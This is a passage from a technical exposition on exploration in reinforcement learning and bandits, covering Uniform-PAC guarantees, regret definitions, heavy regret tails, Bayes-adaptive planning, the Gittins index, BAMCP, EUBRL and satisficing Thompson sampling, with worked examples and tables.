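Dann and colleagues proposed Uniform-PAC to get both kinds of guarantee from one condition. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) stays below its polynomial bound for every ε > 0 at once. An agent that settles for a loss of 0.05 in every episode fails this condition, because the bound also limits the number of episodes with a loss above 0.01, above 0.001 and so on. The agent that makes large mistakes in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on also fails, because the number of those mistakes grows without limit.

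Ordinary PAC follows at once for any chosen ε. Convergence to the best policies also follows, because above any level, however small, only finitely many losses remain. To get a regret bound, note that an episode with a loss of 0.3 adds 1 to N(ε) for every ε below 0.3. Adding up N(ε) over all values of ε therefore recovers the total loss. Over T episodes, the count can't exceed T, so

regret ≤ ∫ min(T, N(ε)) dε, for ε from 0 to H.

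If N(ε) ≤ C/ε², the minimum is at most T for ε up to √(C/T), and that range contributes at most √(CT). The rest contributes less than another √(CT), so regret is at most 2√(CT), the usual square-root rate. The best possible C for episodic MDPs is about S·A·H³, which Steier credits Zhang and colleagues with confirming. Substituting this value for C gives the worst-case regret rate above.

Existing algorithms did not meet the condition. Many explore by adding a bonus of about √(ln T / n) to the estimated value of an action they have tried n times. As T grows, the bonus of a neglected action grows too, so the agent returns to it infinitely often, however bad it has looked. Dann and colleagues designed UBEV, which uses a bonus of about √(ln ln n / n), plus a term for δ. Since this bonus depends only on n, the agent can permanently stop trying a bad action. Up to logarithmic factors, UBEV's mistake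 count for small ε is S·A·H⁴/ε², which is H times the best possible.

In a test on random MDPs with 3 actions and 10 steps per episode, UBEV learned much faster than an otherwise similar algorithm with the ln T bonus. Some of the older PAC algorithms have polynomial bounds that are too large to be of practical use. Even with only 5 states, they would not have updated their policy once in ten million episodes. To make them learn at all, Dann and colleagues shortened the waiting periods by a factor of 1,000 for two algorithms and a million for a third, which invalidated the guarantees.

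Uniform-PAC also has theoretical limits. Its regret bound holds with probability 1 − δ and places no restriction on the remaining runs. An agent that can permanently drop a bad action can also, with small probability, permanently drop the best one. The impossibility result shows that no Uniform-PAC algorithm can have sublinear expected regret in every environment.

The definition also depends on episodes. It carries over to bandits, where each pull is a one-step episode, but Dann and colleagues left environments without resets as an open problem. They also assumed a finite set of states. According to Steier, later work extended Uniform-PAC to linear value estimates, under a condition that researchers can rarely check.

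### Regret along whose path?

Without resets, regret can mean two different things. One version adds up the gaps at the states the learner visits, so it leaves out any damage from the learner's earlier actions. The other compares the learner's total reward with what an optimal agent would have earned on its own path from the start.

Suppose the agent's first action takes it into one of two rooms, which give rewards of 1 and 0.2 per step, and it can't leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rooms are worth 100 and 20. If the agent picks the poorer room, the gap between the optimal value and its own is 80 at the first step. After that the gap is 0, because no agent could do better in that room. Its regret therefore stays at 80 if we add up the gaps at the states it visits, but grows by 0.8 per step if we compare it with the optimal agent's path, reaching 800,000 after a million steps.

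The first version can miss large losses even when the agent could go back. If leaving the poor room takes n steps without reward, leaving is worth 0.99ⁿ × 100 and staying is worth 20. For n above 160, the best discounted policy is to stay, so the gap remains 0 even though the agent earns a fifth of what it could have earned in the other room.

For undiscounted rewards, Boone shows that the two kinds of accounting agree if the agent can get from any state to any other. With g⋆ again standing for the best average reward per step, regret against the optimal path is

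T·g⋆ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

and its expected value equals the expected sum of the gaps at the visited states, apart from a term that stays bounded as T grows. The gap here has to include lost position as well as lost reward. If a wrong turn costs the agent six steps of reward on the way back, the gap at the wrong turn contains the whole cost, and the gaps on the way back are 0. The bounded term depends only on where the agent starts and where it ends up. The equality relies on every mistake being reversible, so it doesn't extend to traps.

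### The rare disastrous run

Most regret bounds apply to expected regret, the average over all the runs an agent might have. The average of 76 in the two-arm example could come from losing about 76 in every run, or from losing less in almost every run and far more in a few. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, which matters to anyone who runs the agent only once.

Fan and Glynn prove that optimized algorithms have rare but very large losses. For many common types of reward, including normally distributed rewards with a known variance, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as

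1/x,

for x from any small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The result compares logarithms, so it leaves out constant factors. A tail this heavy is roughly the worst that a logarithmic average allows. If the chance of losing a fixed fraction of T fell more slowly than ln T / T, those runs alone would push the average above the order of ln T.

The usual cause is a run of low rewards in the best arm's first few pulls, which drops its estimate below that of the second-best arm. The agent then tries the best arm only about ln T times. With so little new data, a short run of bad luck is enough to keep the mistake going. Overrating the second-best arm is much less dangerous because the agent keeps pulling it. For that mistake to last, the arm's rewards would have to stay unusually high for a number of pulls proportional to T.

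The KL-UCB rule illustrates this. Suppose the arm with mean 0.85 has failed in all n of its pulls, while the agent has accurately estimated the other arm's mean as 0.80. Since d(0, q) = −ln(1 − q), the failed arm's index is 1 − t^(−1/n), which exceeds 0.80 only once t is greater than 5ⁿ. Each further failure therefore makes the agent wait about five times as long before it tries the best arm again.

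| Failures in a row at the start | Chance | Next trial of the best arm | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 300 | round 125 | about 6 |
| 5 | 1 in 13,000 | round 3,125 | about 160 |
| 7 | 1 in 590,000 | round 78,000 | about 3,900 |
| 9 | 1 in 26 million | round 2 million | about 98,000 |

In this example, Fan and Glynn's formula for Bernoulli arms gives an exponent of ln(1 − 0.85)/ln(1 − 0.80), or about 1.18, so the probability of more than x wrong pulls falls roughly like x^(−1.18), slightly faster than 1/x. The exponent approaches 1 as the two means get closer. With normal rewards it is exactly 1 for any gap, because early rewards can be arbitrarily bad. In simulations, Fan and Glynn found these approximations accurate over fairly short horizons.

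A run with very large regret is also hard to recognize from the rewards the agent observes. Fan and Glynn prove that, even when regret is large, the average observed rewards of the worse arms stay close to their true means. In the two-arm example, an observer would see one arm that succeeds 80% of the time, which is its true rate, and another that the agent tried a few times and dropped.

The tail can get even heavier if the designer's assumptions are wrong. If KL-UCB is designed for normal rewards with variance σ² but the real variance is σ₀², the tail's exponent becomes σ²/σ₀². When the real variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent is ½, and expected regret grows at least nearly as fast as √T instead of logarithmically.

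Correlated rewards have a similar effect. Fan and Glynn consider a best arm that succeeds 80% of the time and a second-best arm that succeeds 75% of the time. With independent rewards, the exponent is 1.16. It falls to 0.50 when the best arm's failures come in streaks, with an 87.5% chance of success after a success and 50% after a failure, even though the arm still succeeds 80% of the time overall.

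### What a thinner tail costs

A designer can make these runs rarer by having the agent explore more. Fan and Glynn divide the divergence in the KL-UCB rule by 1 + b, which raises the index of arms with few pulls. This multiplies both the growth rate of expected regret and the tail exponent by 1 + b. In the two-arm example, setting b = 1 raises the leading term of expected regret over a million rounds from 76 to 153. After nine failures in a row, the agent returns to the best arm around round 1,400 instead of round 2 million.

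No algorithm can avoid this extra exploration. Suppose an algorithm's probability of pulling a worse arm in a fixed fraction of the T rounds falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) in every bandit of a class. Fan and Glynn prove that its expected number of worse pulls must then be at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins minimum. The extra exploration also makes the algorithm more robust to wrong assumptions. For normal rewards, regret stays logarithmic as long as the real variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one.

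With any fixed b, the tail still falls only as a power of x. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, determine what an agent has to give up for a tail that falls exponentially. They consider algorithms whose regret grows at most like T^β in each fixed bandit and at most like T^α in the worst case, with α at least ½ and β no larger than α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest achievable probability of a regret above x in a fixed bandit is

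e^(−T^β) if the agent knows T in advance, and e^(−x^β) if it doesn't,

for x above the order of T^β. Logarithmic regret corresponds to β = 0, where the exponential decay disappears. With α = β = ½ and a million rounds, the formulas give e^(−1000) for any such x if T is known, and e^(−100) for x = 10,000 if it isn't. In exchange, regret in an easy bandit may grow like √T instead of ln T.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues compare an algorithm chosen only for its expected regret to an investment portfolio chosen only for its expected return. Whether it is worth accepting higher expected regret to reduce the risk of a very bad run depends on how many times the agent will be run. A company that runs thousands of small, independent experiments can average over the bad runs, but a hospital that runs one trial has no other runs to offset a bad result.

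*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) bounds the tail of the regret distribution for a version of KL-UCB that doesn't assume a particular family of reward distributions. When rewards can take only finitely many values, such as star ratings, the upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly, so the power-law tail isn't limited to textbook distributions.

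*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) counts only the shortfall below a target reward. If at least one arm meets the target, the expected shortfall of the paper's algorithm, SELECT-LITE, stays below a constant, and a light-tailed bound on the shortfall holds for every T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues bound the full regret, but their tail bound weakens as T grows.

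## How should an agent explore when every reward counts from the first step?

A regret bound that holds for every environment in a class also has to cover environments the designer considers very unlikely. In the Bayesian approach, the designer instead supplies a prior, a probability distribution over the environments the agent might face. A policy π is now a complete plan, which picks each action from everything the agent has observed so far. Its score is

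B(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

averaged over the environments in the prior as well as over chance. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest score.

B(π) looks like J(π), the expected return of a finished policy, but it counts reward from the first step of learning, so any reward the agent gives up to learn lowers B(π). In a bandit, the Bayes-optimal policy also minimizes discounted regret averaged over the prior.

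### Beliefs as part of the state

The agent doesn't know its environment, but it does know its own history. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe how this turns learning into a planning problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, h), where s is the agent's state in the environment and h is the history of states and actions so far. Bayes' rule converts h into a belief P(M | h), the probability that the environment is the MDP M. The chance of moving to s′ after action a is then an average over all the candidate MDPs:

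P(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ_M P(M | h) · P_M(s′ | s, a).

The agent arrives in the pair (s′, h′), where h′ is the old history plus the latest step. All the probabilities in this larger MDP are known, so the usual Bellman equation applies, which defines the value of a state by the best action's reward and the value of what follows:

V(s, h) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, h, a) · V(s′, h′) ].

Guez and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions, but the same construction works for unknown rewards.

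The equation needs no separate bonus for exploring. An informative action leads to a history h′ from which the agent can choose better, which raises V(s′, h′) on average. Taking the maximum compares this gain with the immediate reward the agent gives up, in the same units. V also includes all future reward along the agent's own path, so it reflects any lasting damage from an early action, which a sum of gaps at the visited states can miss. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count this treatment of exploration among the main advantages of the Bayesian approach.

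### A safe arm and an unknown arm

A bandit small enough to solve by hand shows how the equation works. A safe arm pays 0.6 in every round. A second arm pays 1 or 0, and the agent's prior for its success rate is uniform between 0 and 1. After s successes and f failures on that arm, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

p = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

So p is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

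Suppose first that the agent gets one trial and only its later choice counts, as with simple regret. It should use the trial on the unknown arm. After a success it picks that arm again, for an expected reward of 2/3, and after a failure it picks the safe arm, for 0.6. Its expected reward is therefore ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633, compared with 0.6 without the trial.

If total reward counts, the first trial costs 0.1, because the unknown arm pays only 0.5 on average. Whether the trial is worth that depends on how many rounds remain. Let V(h, s, f) be the highest expected total over the last h rounds, with no discounting. V is 0 when h = 0, and otherwise

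V(h, s, f) = max{ 0.6h, p + p·V(h−1, s+1, f) + (1−p)·V(h−1, s, f+1) }.

The first option is to take the safe arm for all the remaining rounds. An agent that switches to the safe arm has no reason to switch back, since it learns nothing there and has fewer and fewer rounds left to use new information.

Backward induction solves the equation from the last round to the first. Take three rounds. With one round left, the agent picks the larger of p and 0.6. With two rounds left, after a success, another trial is worth

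2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367,

which beats the safe arm's 1.2. After a failure, another trial is worth 1/3 + 0.6 = 0.933, so the agent switches to the safe arm. Trying the unknown arm first is therefore worth

0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783.

Three rounds on the safe arm pay 1.8, so the agent should never try the unknown arm at all.

With four rounds, the answer changes. The table lists the values from the end backwards.

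| Rounds left | Results so far | p | Try the unknown arm | Stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | two successes | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | one success, one failure | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | two failures | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 3 | one success | 0.667 | 2.067 | 1.8 |
| 3 | one failure | 0.333 | 1.533 | 1.8 |
| 4 | none | 0.5 | 2.433 | 2.4 |

The last row uses the better option from each of the two rows above it: 0.5 + ½ × 2.067 + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433. Exploring gives a higher expected total reward when there are at least four rounds. With five rounds, the total is 3.087, compared with 3 without exploring.

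In both cases, the trial lowers the expected reward of its own round by 0.1, but its benefit grows with the number of rounds. With three rounds in all, it raises the expected reward of the other two from 1.2 to 1.283, a gain of 0.083, which doesn't make up for the loss. With four, it raises the expected reward of the other three from 1.8 to 1.933, a gain of 0.133, which does.

Part of that benefit comes from being able to reconsider. An agent that tried the unknown arm once and then committed to the better-looking arm would expect 0.5 + 3 × 0.633 = 2.4 over four rounds, the same as if it always chose the safe arm. The remaining 0.033 comes from returning to the safe arm if the unknown arm succeeds at first and then fails.

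### The Gittins index

Backward induction becomes slow with several unknown arms because the agent has to consider every combination of results. According to formulas in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015), three unknown arms and 100 rounds require about 1.1 billion evaluations of V. In 1974, Gittins and Jones found a way to evaluate each arm separately when rewards are discounted over an endless run. For the same example, their method needs on the order of 4,900 evaluations, and the results can be reused for any number of arms.

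The method compares an uncertain arm with a safe one. Suppose the agent can choose only between the uncertain arm and a safe arm that pays λ. For low λ it should try the uncertain arm, and for high λ it should take the safe payment. The Gittins index is the λ at which the two are equally good. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, writes the advantage of having the uncertain arm available as

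V(b, λ) = max{ m(b) − λ + γ·E[V(b′, λ)], 0 },

where b is the current belief about the arm, m(b) its expected reward and b′ the belief after one more trial. The index is the smallest λ for which V(b, λ) = 0.

An equivalent definition, which Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, also gives, doesn't mention a safe arm:

G(b) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

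τ is a rule for when to stop pulling the arm, which may depend on the results so far. The index is the highest expected discounted reward per expected discounted round that any stopping rule can achieve. For the arm with the uniform prior and γ = 0.9, suppose the agent stops if the first trial fails and otherwise continues forever. The expected discounted reward is 0.5 + ½ × 9 × 2/3 = 3.5 and the expected discounted time is 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so the ratio is 0.636. This is above 0.6, so the arm is worth trying even when a safe arm with a reward of 0.6 per round is available. Better stopping rules raise the ratio to 0.7029.

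By the index theorem, always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. The following values for the uniform prior are from Weber (γ = 0.9) and Villar and colleagues (γ = 0.99).

| Results so far | Expected reward | Index, γ = 0.9 | Index, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.7029 | 0.8699 |
| one success | 0.667 | 0.8001 | 0.9102 |
| one failure | 0.333 | 0.5001 | 0.7005 |
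| two failures | 0.250 | 0.3796 | 0.5671 |
| one success, one failure | 0.500 | 0.6346 | 0.7844 |
| three successes, three failures | 0.500 | 0.5809 | 0.6952 |

The more patient agent values the same arm more highly in every row. It discounts later rounds very little, so a good arm would remain valuable for a long time, and finding one justifies more failed trials. At γ = 0.99, the agent should try the untested arm even if a safe arm gives a reward of 0.85 per round, while at γ = 0.9 it should choose the safe arm if that reward is above about 0.70. The gap between the index and the expected reward measures what is left to learn, so one success and one failure give a higher index than three of each, although the expected reward is 0.5 in both cases.

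Looking only one trial ahead does not give the same ranking. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes a problem in which an agent pays to open boxes and finally keeps the contents of one. The agent already has an open box worth 10 and can open two closed boxes for 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing, and the second contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6 for the second. But the agent can open the other box if the one it opens is empty, so starting with the first box earns 11.3 on average and starting with the second earns 11.4. The indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so they correctly rank the second box higher.

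The theorem holds only under strict conditions. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) explains that it works because an arm doesn't change while the agent pulls another, so the agent can postpone a trial and still make it later. In a general MDP, an action can move the agent away from the states it was going to investigate.

The theorem also fails when the final round is fixed, because every arm's value then changes as fewer rounds remain. A modified index limits the stopping rule to the remaining rounds. Villar and colleagues calculate that, without discounting, an untried treatment has an index of 0.8558 with 80 patients left, 0.8107 with 40, and 0.5000 with one, when no later patient can benefit from what is learned. The modified index is usually close to optimal, though no theorem guarantees this. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon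 Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) describes how to calculate the index for normally distributed rewards.

### When the best plan ends on the wrong arm

In the safe-arm problem with γ = 0.9, one failure on the first trial lowers the unknown arm's index from 0.7029 to 0.5001. The agent switches to the safe arm and never returns, because pulling the safe arm gives it no new information and the index stays at 0.5001. If the unknown arm's true success rate is 0.8, this happens in 20% of runs. In other runs the agent gives up later, for example after a success followed by two failures. Based on the index values, the agent has a total chance of about 28% of permanently abandoning the better arm.

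In 1974, Michael Rothschild described a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on its price and experiments with two prices. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it can settle on the less profitable price and never find out, which economists call incomplete learning.

Giving up on the unknown arm after one failure is correct under the discounted objective, even though the agent's belief still gives that arm a 16% chance of being better than the safe one. Another trial would reduce the expected immediate reward by 0.6 − 1/3 = 0.267, and the possible later gains, weighted by their probability and discounted, don't make up for that. The plan already accounts for the chance of abandoning a better arm, and any plan that did so less often would earn less on average over the prior.

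A patient agent makes the mistake less often. At γ = 0.99, the index after one failure is 0.7005, so the agent tries again, and it stops only when a second failure lowers the index to 0.5671. If the arm's true success rate is 0.8, the chance of abandoning it falls to 6 or 7%, but stays above zero for any discount factor below 1.

The same behaviour does very badly under cumulative regret. An agent stuck on the safe arm loses 0.2 per round, or 200,000 over a million rounds. Discounted at γ = 0.9 to the moment the agent switches, those losses total only 2. The discounted Bayes-optimal agent can therefore stop sampling an arm for good, which means it isn't consistent in the sense that the Lai–Robbins bound requires. As Villar and colleagues note, an agent has to keep sampling every arm, however bad it has looked, if its average regret is to go to zero in every bandit.

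Incomplete learning also differs from deliberately aiming for a good-enough action. The Bayes-optimal agent aims for the best arm, and it stops exploring only when it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

### How Thompson sampling and UCB differ

Thompson sampling uses the same prior and beliefs but doesn't plan ahead. It picks each arm with probability equal to that arm's chance of being the best. In the safe-arm problem, the unknown arm has a 40% chance of beating 0.6, so the agent tries it 40% of the time in the first round. It would do the same whether it had a million rounds left or only one, even though trying the unknown arm in the last round lowers expected reward. If the first trial of the unknown arm succeeds, the agent still picks the safe arm 36% of the time in the next round.

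Over four rounds of this problem, Thompson sampling earns 2.325 on average, compared with 2.433 for the Bayes-optimal plan and 2.4 for an agent that never explores. So in a very short run, an exploration rule that ignores the time left can do worse than no exploration. Over a long run, Thompson sampling earns more than the safe arm because it eventually finds out whether the unknown arm is better, whereas an agent that never tries the unknown arm forgoes an average of 0.08 per round.

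The UCB rule that Villar and colleagues test, a simpler relative of KL-UCB, gives each arm the index

p + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n the number of observations of the arm, including two imaginary ones for the prior. The second term grows with t for a neglected arm. In a problem with a last round, the amount by which the Bayesian index exceeds the expected reward does the opposite and shrinks to zero as the end approaches.

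Both rules have the advantage of not requiring the designer to specify a discount factor or a final round. The Bayes-optimal policy is best only for the horizon used to compute it.

To compare the rules, Villar and colleagues simulated a trial 10,000 times under each one, with 148 patients and two treatments that succeed in 30% and 50% of cases. They used a damped version of Thompson sampling that starts close to equal randomisation. The last column shows the chance that the trial detects the difference between the treatments.

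| Rule | Successes | Patients on the better treatment | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 50% | 81% |
| Thompson sampling, damped | 64.9 | 69% | 80% |
| UCB | 66.0 | 72% | 80% |
| Greedy | 67.8 | 78% | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 86% | 36% |
| Index for a fixed horizon | 70.7 | 88% | 28% |

Giving everyone the better treatment would have led to 74 successes. The index rules came within four successes of that, and achieved about 11 more than equal randomisation. The greedy rule also did well on average, but its results varied much more from trial to trial than those of the Gittins index, with a standard deviation of 12.0 successes compared with 7.1.

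The table covers only one pair of success rates, while the index rules aim for the best average over the prior. Still, it shows why people who run trials might not want an optimal rule of this kind. The two index rules gave the worse treatment to fewer than 20 patients on average, usually too few for a statistical test to confirm that it is worse. That is the right result if only these 148 patients count, but the objective leaves out most of the people who stand to benefit if doctors will use the trial's results to treat thousands of others.

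### Planning with simulated futures

The Bayes-optimal policy can now be calculated for common bandits, so the usual objection that no one can calculate it is out of date for them. Edwards calculated the index for 5,151 belief states of an arm with rewards of 0 or 1, accurate to about four decimal places, in just over four minutes on one desktop processor. The calculation gets harder as γ approaches 1 and when describing a belief requires several continuous quantities.

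The objection still holds for MDPs. With only 5 states and 2 actions, each step can extend the history in 10 ways, so there are up to ten billion histories after ten steps. The planner can merge histories that lead to the same belief, but the number of beliefs still grows too fast for an exact solution in all but tiny problems. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations, such as training an agent on many tasks so that it learns to approximate the optimal behaviour.

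Guez and colleagues plan by simulation. Their algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), builds a tree of possible futures before each real action. Every simulation starts by drawing one MDP at random from the agent's current beliefs. The simulation then follows a path through the tree, and at each point it picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average return from that action in earlier simulations, N the number of visits to that point and n the number of times the search has picked the action there. When the path leaves the tree, the algorithm adds a new branch and estimates the rest of the return with a simple default policy. It then updates the averages along the path. When the time for planning runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

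The formula for picking actions looks like UCB, but the tree search explores only simulated futures. A poor choice there wastes a little computing time but loses no reward. The average returns from the search include the value of real exploration, because a simulated path that reveals useful information also includes the better decisions that follow.

Drawing one MDP per simulation saves a lot of computation, since the algorithm doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule at each point in the tree. The beliefs along each path are still correct, because an MDP that makes a sequence of events likely produces that sequence in more simulations and so has more influence on the averages along that path. BAMCP also draws only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs. In one demonstration, it planned in a grid with infinitely many states.

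Guez and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations grows, the estimated value of the current state converges to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value, where ε is the level at which a simulation stops because later rewards are too small to matter. They also checked the algorithm on bandits, where the Gittins index gives the exact answer. The theorem gives no error bound for the second or so the agent has at each step.

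The evidence for that comes from four standard test problems, with planning limited to 0.25 to 1.5 seconds per step. BAMCP collected the most reward on all four. Its lead was tiny on a task called Double-loop (387.6 against 386 for the next best method) and large on a grid called Grid10 (32.7 against 21.8). In a maze it collected 965, against 818 for the next best method. The 818 comes from an earlier paper that didn't report planning times. Thompson sampling applied to whole MDPs scored 377 on Double-loop, also in an earlier paper. Each method ran with its best parameter setting, which a designer wouldn't know in advance for a new problem.

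### A cheaper planner with a bonus

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, published in December 2025, take a different approach. Their planner holds the agent's current belief fixed and solves an ordinary MDP with the average transition probabilities and rewards under that belief. This is far cheaper than searching through future beliefs. But if beliefs can't change, information has no value, and the planner needs some other reason to explore. Ma and Lee therefore replace the expected reward r̄ with

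(1 − u)·r̄(s, a) + u·E(s, a),

where E(s, a) measures how uncertain the agent is about the result of action a in state s, and u is E(s, a) divided by its largest possible value. In familiar territory, u is close to 0 and the agent goes by expected reward. In unfamiliar territory, u is close to 1 and the agent mostly ignores its unreliable estimate of the reward. A conventional bonus would add to that estimate and keep its errors.

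This is the kind of separate exploration bonus that the Bayes-adaptive equation doesn't need. EUBRL approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour, and its guarantees concern regret in every discounted MDP with S states and A actions. With high probability, the sum of the gaps at the visited states after T steps is at most on the order of

√(S·A·T)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²·A/(1 − γ)²,

leaving out logarithms. Once T reaches S³·A/(1 − γ), the first term dominates and matches the best possible rate. Ma and Lee also prove a nearly optimal bound on the sample complexity of exploration, and to their knowledge no earlier algorithm that learns from its own experience had one for discounted MDPs.

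The guarantee needs a lot of data to become tight. With 5 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.99, the threshold for T is 25,000 steps. Ma and Lee's test on Chain, a noisy problem with 5 states and 2 actions, lasted 1,000 steps. EUBRL collected an average of 3,473 in reward, barely more than the 3,465 collected by an older method with a variance-based bonus. Thompson sampling collected 3,158, and the same fixed-belief planner without a bonus collected 3,078. On a second task with two loops, the planner without a bonus fell much further behind EUBRL, collecting 233 against 395.

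These results support the argument that a planner with a fixed belief explores too little. They don't show how much reward EUBRL loses compared with a planner that looks ahead through changing beliefs, because neither comparison includes BAMCP. BEETLE, an older method that does address the Bayes-adaptive problem, collected only 1,754 on Chain, so a poor approximation to the right objective can earn less reward than a good solution to a simpler one.

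### What if the prior is wrong?

Even exact planning gives the best average only over the designer's prior. Suppose the designer of the safe-arm agent chose too pessimistic a prior, equivalent to a uniform one followed by two failures. The unknown arm's index then starts at 0.3796 for γ = 0.9 and at 0.5671 for γ = 0.99. Both are below 0.6, so neither agent ever tries the arm or collects the data that would usually correct a bad prior.

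EUBRL has the same weakness. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit with a confidently wrong prior. The agent's uncertainty is so low from the start that, with high probability, it keeps pulling the worse arm indefinitely. Their regret guarantees hold only if the prior's influence fades as data come in and the weight on uncertainty is large enough.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how to express prior knowledge is difficult, but point out that designers often know something useful. For example, an online shop can expect a customer who has put one of a brand's products in the basket to like the brand's other products. An agent that starts with such knowledge needs fewer trials that lose reward. One of Ma and Lee's tasks was a long corridor where moves worked in much the same way everywhere. A prior that shared what the agent learned in one place with all the others reduced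 the number of steps it needed.

Designers who are unsure about an arm can choose a wider prior. For normally distributed rewards, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that raising the prior's variance never lowers the arm's index, so a wider prior never makes the agent less willing to try that arm.

Another protection is to add a random amount to each arm's index that shrinks as data on that arm accumulate. The agent then never drops an arm completely, whatever its prior. In the simulated trial of Villar and colleagues, this change reduced the average number of successes from 70.2 to 65.5 but raised the chance of detecting the difference between the treatments from 36% to 79%.

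## When is it better not to look for the best action?

If a bandit has enough arms, an agent can spend all its time looking for the best one. Thompson sampling and UCB rules are designed to converge on that arm however long it takes, and even with an accurate prior they can leave good arms unused while they search.

### Too many arms

Russo and Van Roy give an example in which it is better not to look for the best action. A bandit has K arms, and each arm's reward is fixed, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The agent learns an arm's reward from a single pull, but the chance that any algorithm has tried the best arm within t rounds is still at most t/K. With a million arms and 1,000 rounds, that chance is at most 0.1%. However, the best of 1,000 different arms gives a reward of about 0.999 on average, so further search could add only about 0.001 on average.

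Thompson sampling searches for the best arm anyway. It picks each arm with a probability equal to the chance that the arm is the best, and the best arm is almost certainly among the 999,000 that the agent hasn't tried. So in nearly every round it pulls a new arm, which gives an average reward of 0.5. KL-UCB usually starts by trying every arm once, which would take a million rounds.

With infinitely many arms, Thompson sampling never pulls the same arm twice. Its regret averages ½ per round, so its discounted regret is 1/(2(1−γ)), or 50 at γ = 0.99.

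Suppose the agent instead keeps the first arm that gives at least 1 − ε. Each new arm qualifies with probability ε, so the search takes 1/ε pulls on average. The agent loses an average of ε/2 in every round, plus an extra ½ for each arm it rejects. Its discounted regret is therefore at most

1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1−γ)).

The first term is the loss from searching, and the second is the loss from settling for less than the best action. Their sum is smallest at a tolerance of ε = √(1−γ), where it equals 1/√(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this tolerance is 0.1 and the regret is at most 10. The table gives the exact values.

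| Tolerance ε | Discounted regret, γ = 0.99 | Discounted regret, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Thompson sampling) | 50 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 25.4 | 50.0 |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 34.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.2 | 11.9 | 102.0 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 250.5 |

A more patient agent should be choosier. In this bandit, the best tolerance also gives the Bayes-optimal policy. At γ = 0.99, the Gittins index of an untried arm is 0.909, so the Bayes-optimal agent keeps the first arm whose reward exceeds 0.909. Searching for the best arm here would be a mistake under discounted regret.

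*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) discusses the practical case of a website that recommends products to a single visitor. The catalogue is enormous, and there is no way to know how often the visitor will return. Discounted regret fits this case well because it equals the expected total regret until the interaction ends, if the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ after each round. With γ = 0.99, the interaction lasts 100 rounds on average.

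### Satisficing Thompson sampling

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisfice" to mean settling for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. Russo and Van Roy define a satisficing action Ã as one that is close to the best action but takes less information about the environment to identify. In the bandit above, Ã is the first arm on the list whose mean reward is within a tolerance D of the highest possible reward.

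The agent doesn't know which arm that is, especially if rewards are noisy. Satisficing Thompson sampling therefore picks each arm with the probability, under current beliefs, that it is Ã. With infinitely many arms, each round has three steps:

1. For every arm tried so far, draw a plausible mean reward from the current beliefs.
2. Go through these arms in the order in which the agent first tried them, and pull the first one whose drawn mean is within D of the highest possible reward.
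3. If no arm qualifies, pull a new one.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the prior is uniform, D is 0.1 and the agent has tried only one arm. After one successful pull, the chance that the arm's mean is at least 0.9 is 19%, so the agent pulls the arm again with that probability and otherwise tries a new one. The probability is 1% after one failed pull and 69% after ten successes in ten pulls. The agent gradually commits to an arm that keeps succeeding and quickly abandons most of the others.

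In problems where arms share features, Russo and colleagues have the agent draw a complete environment from its beliefs and find the best action there. If any actions it has already tried come within the tolerance of that best action in the same environment, the agent takes the one it tried earliest. Otherwise it takes the best action. With a tolerance of zero, this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

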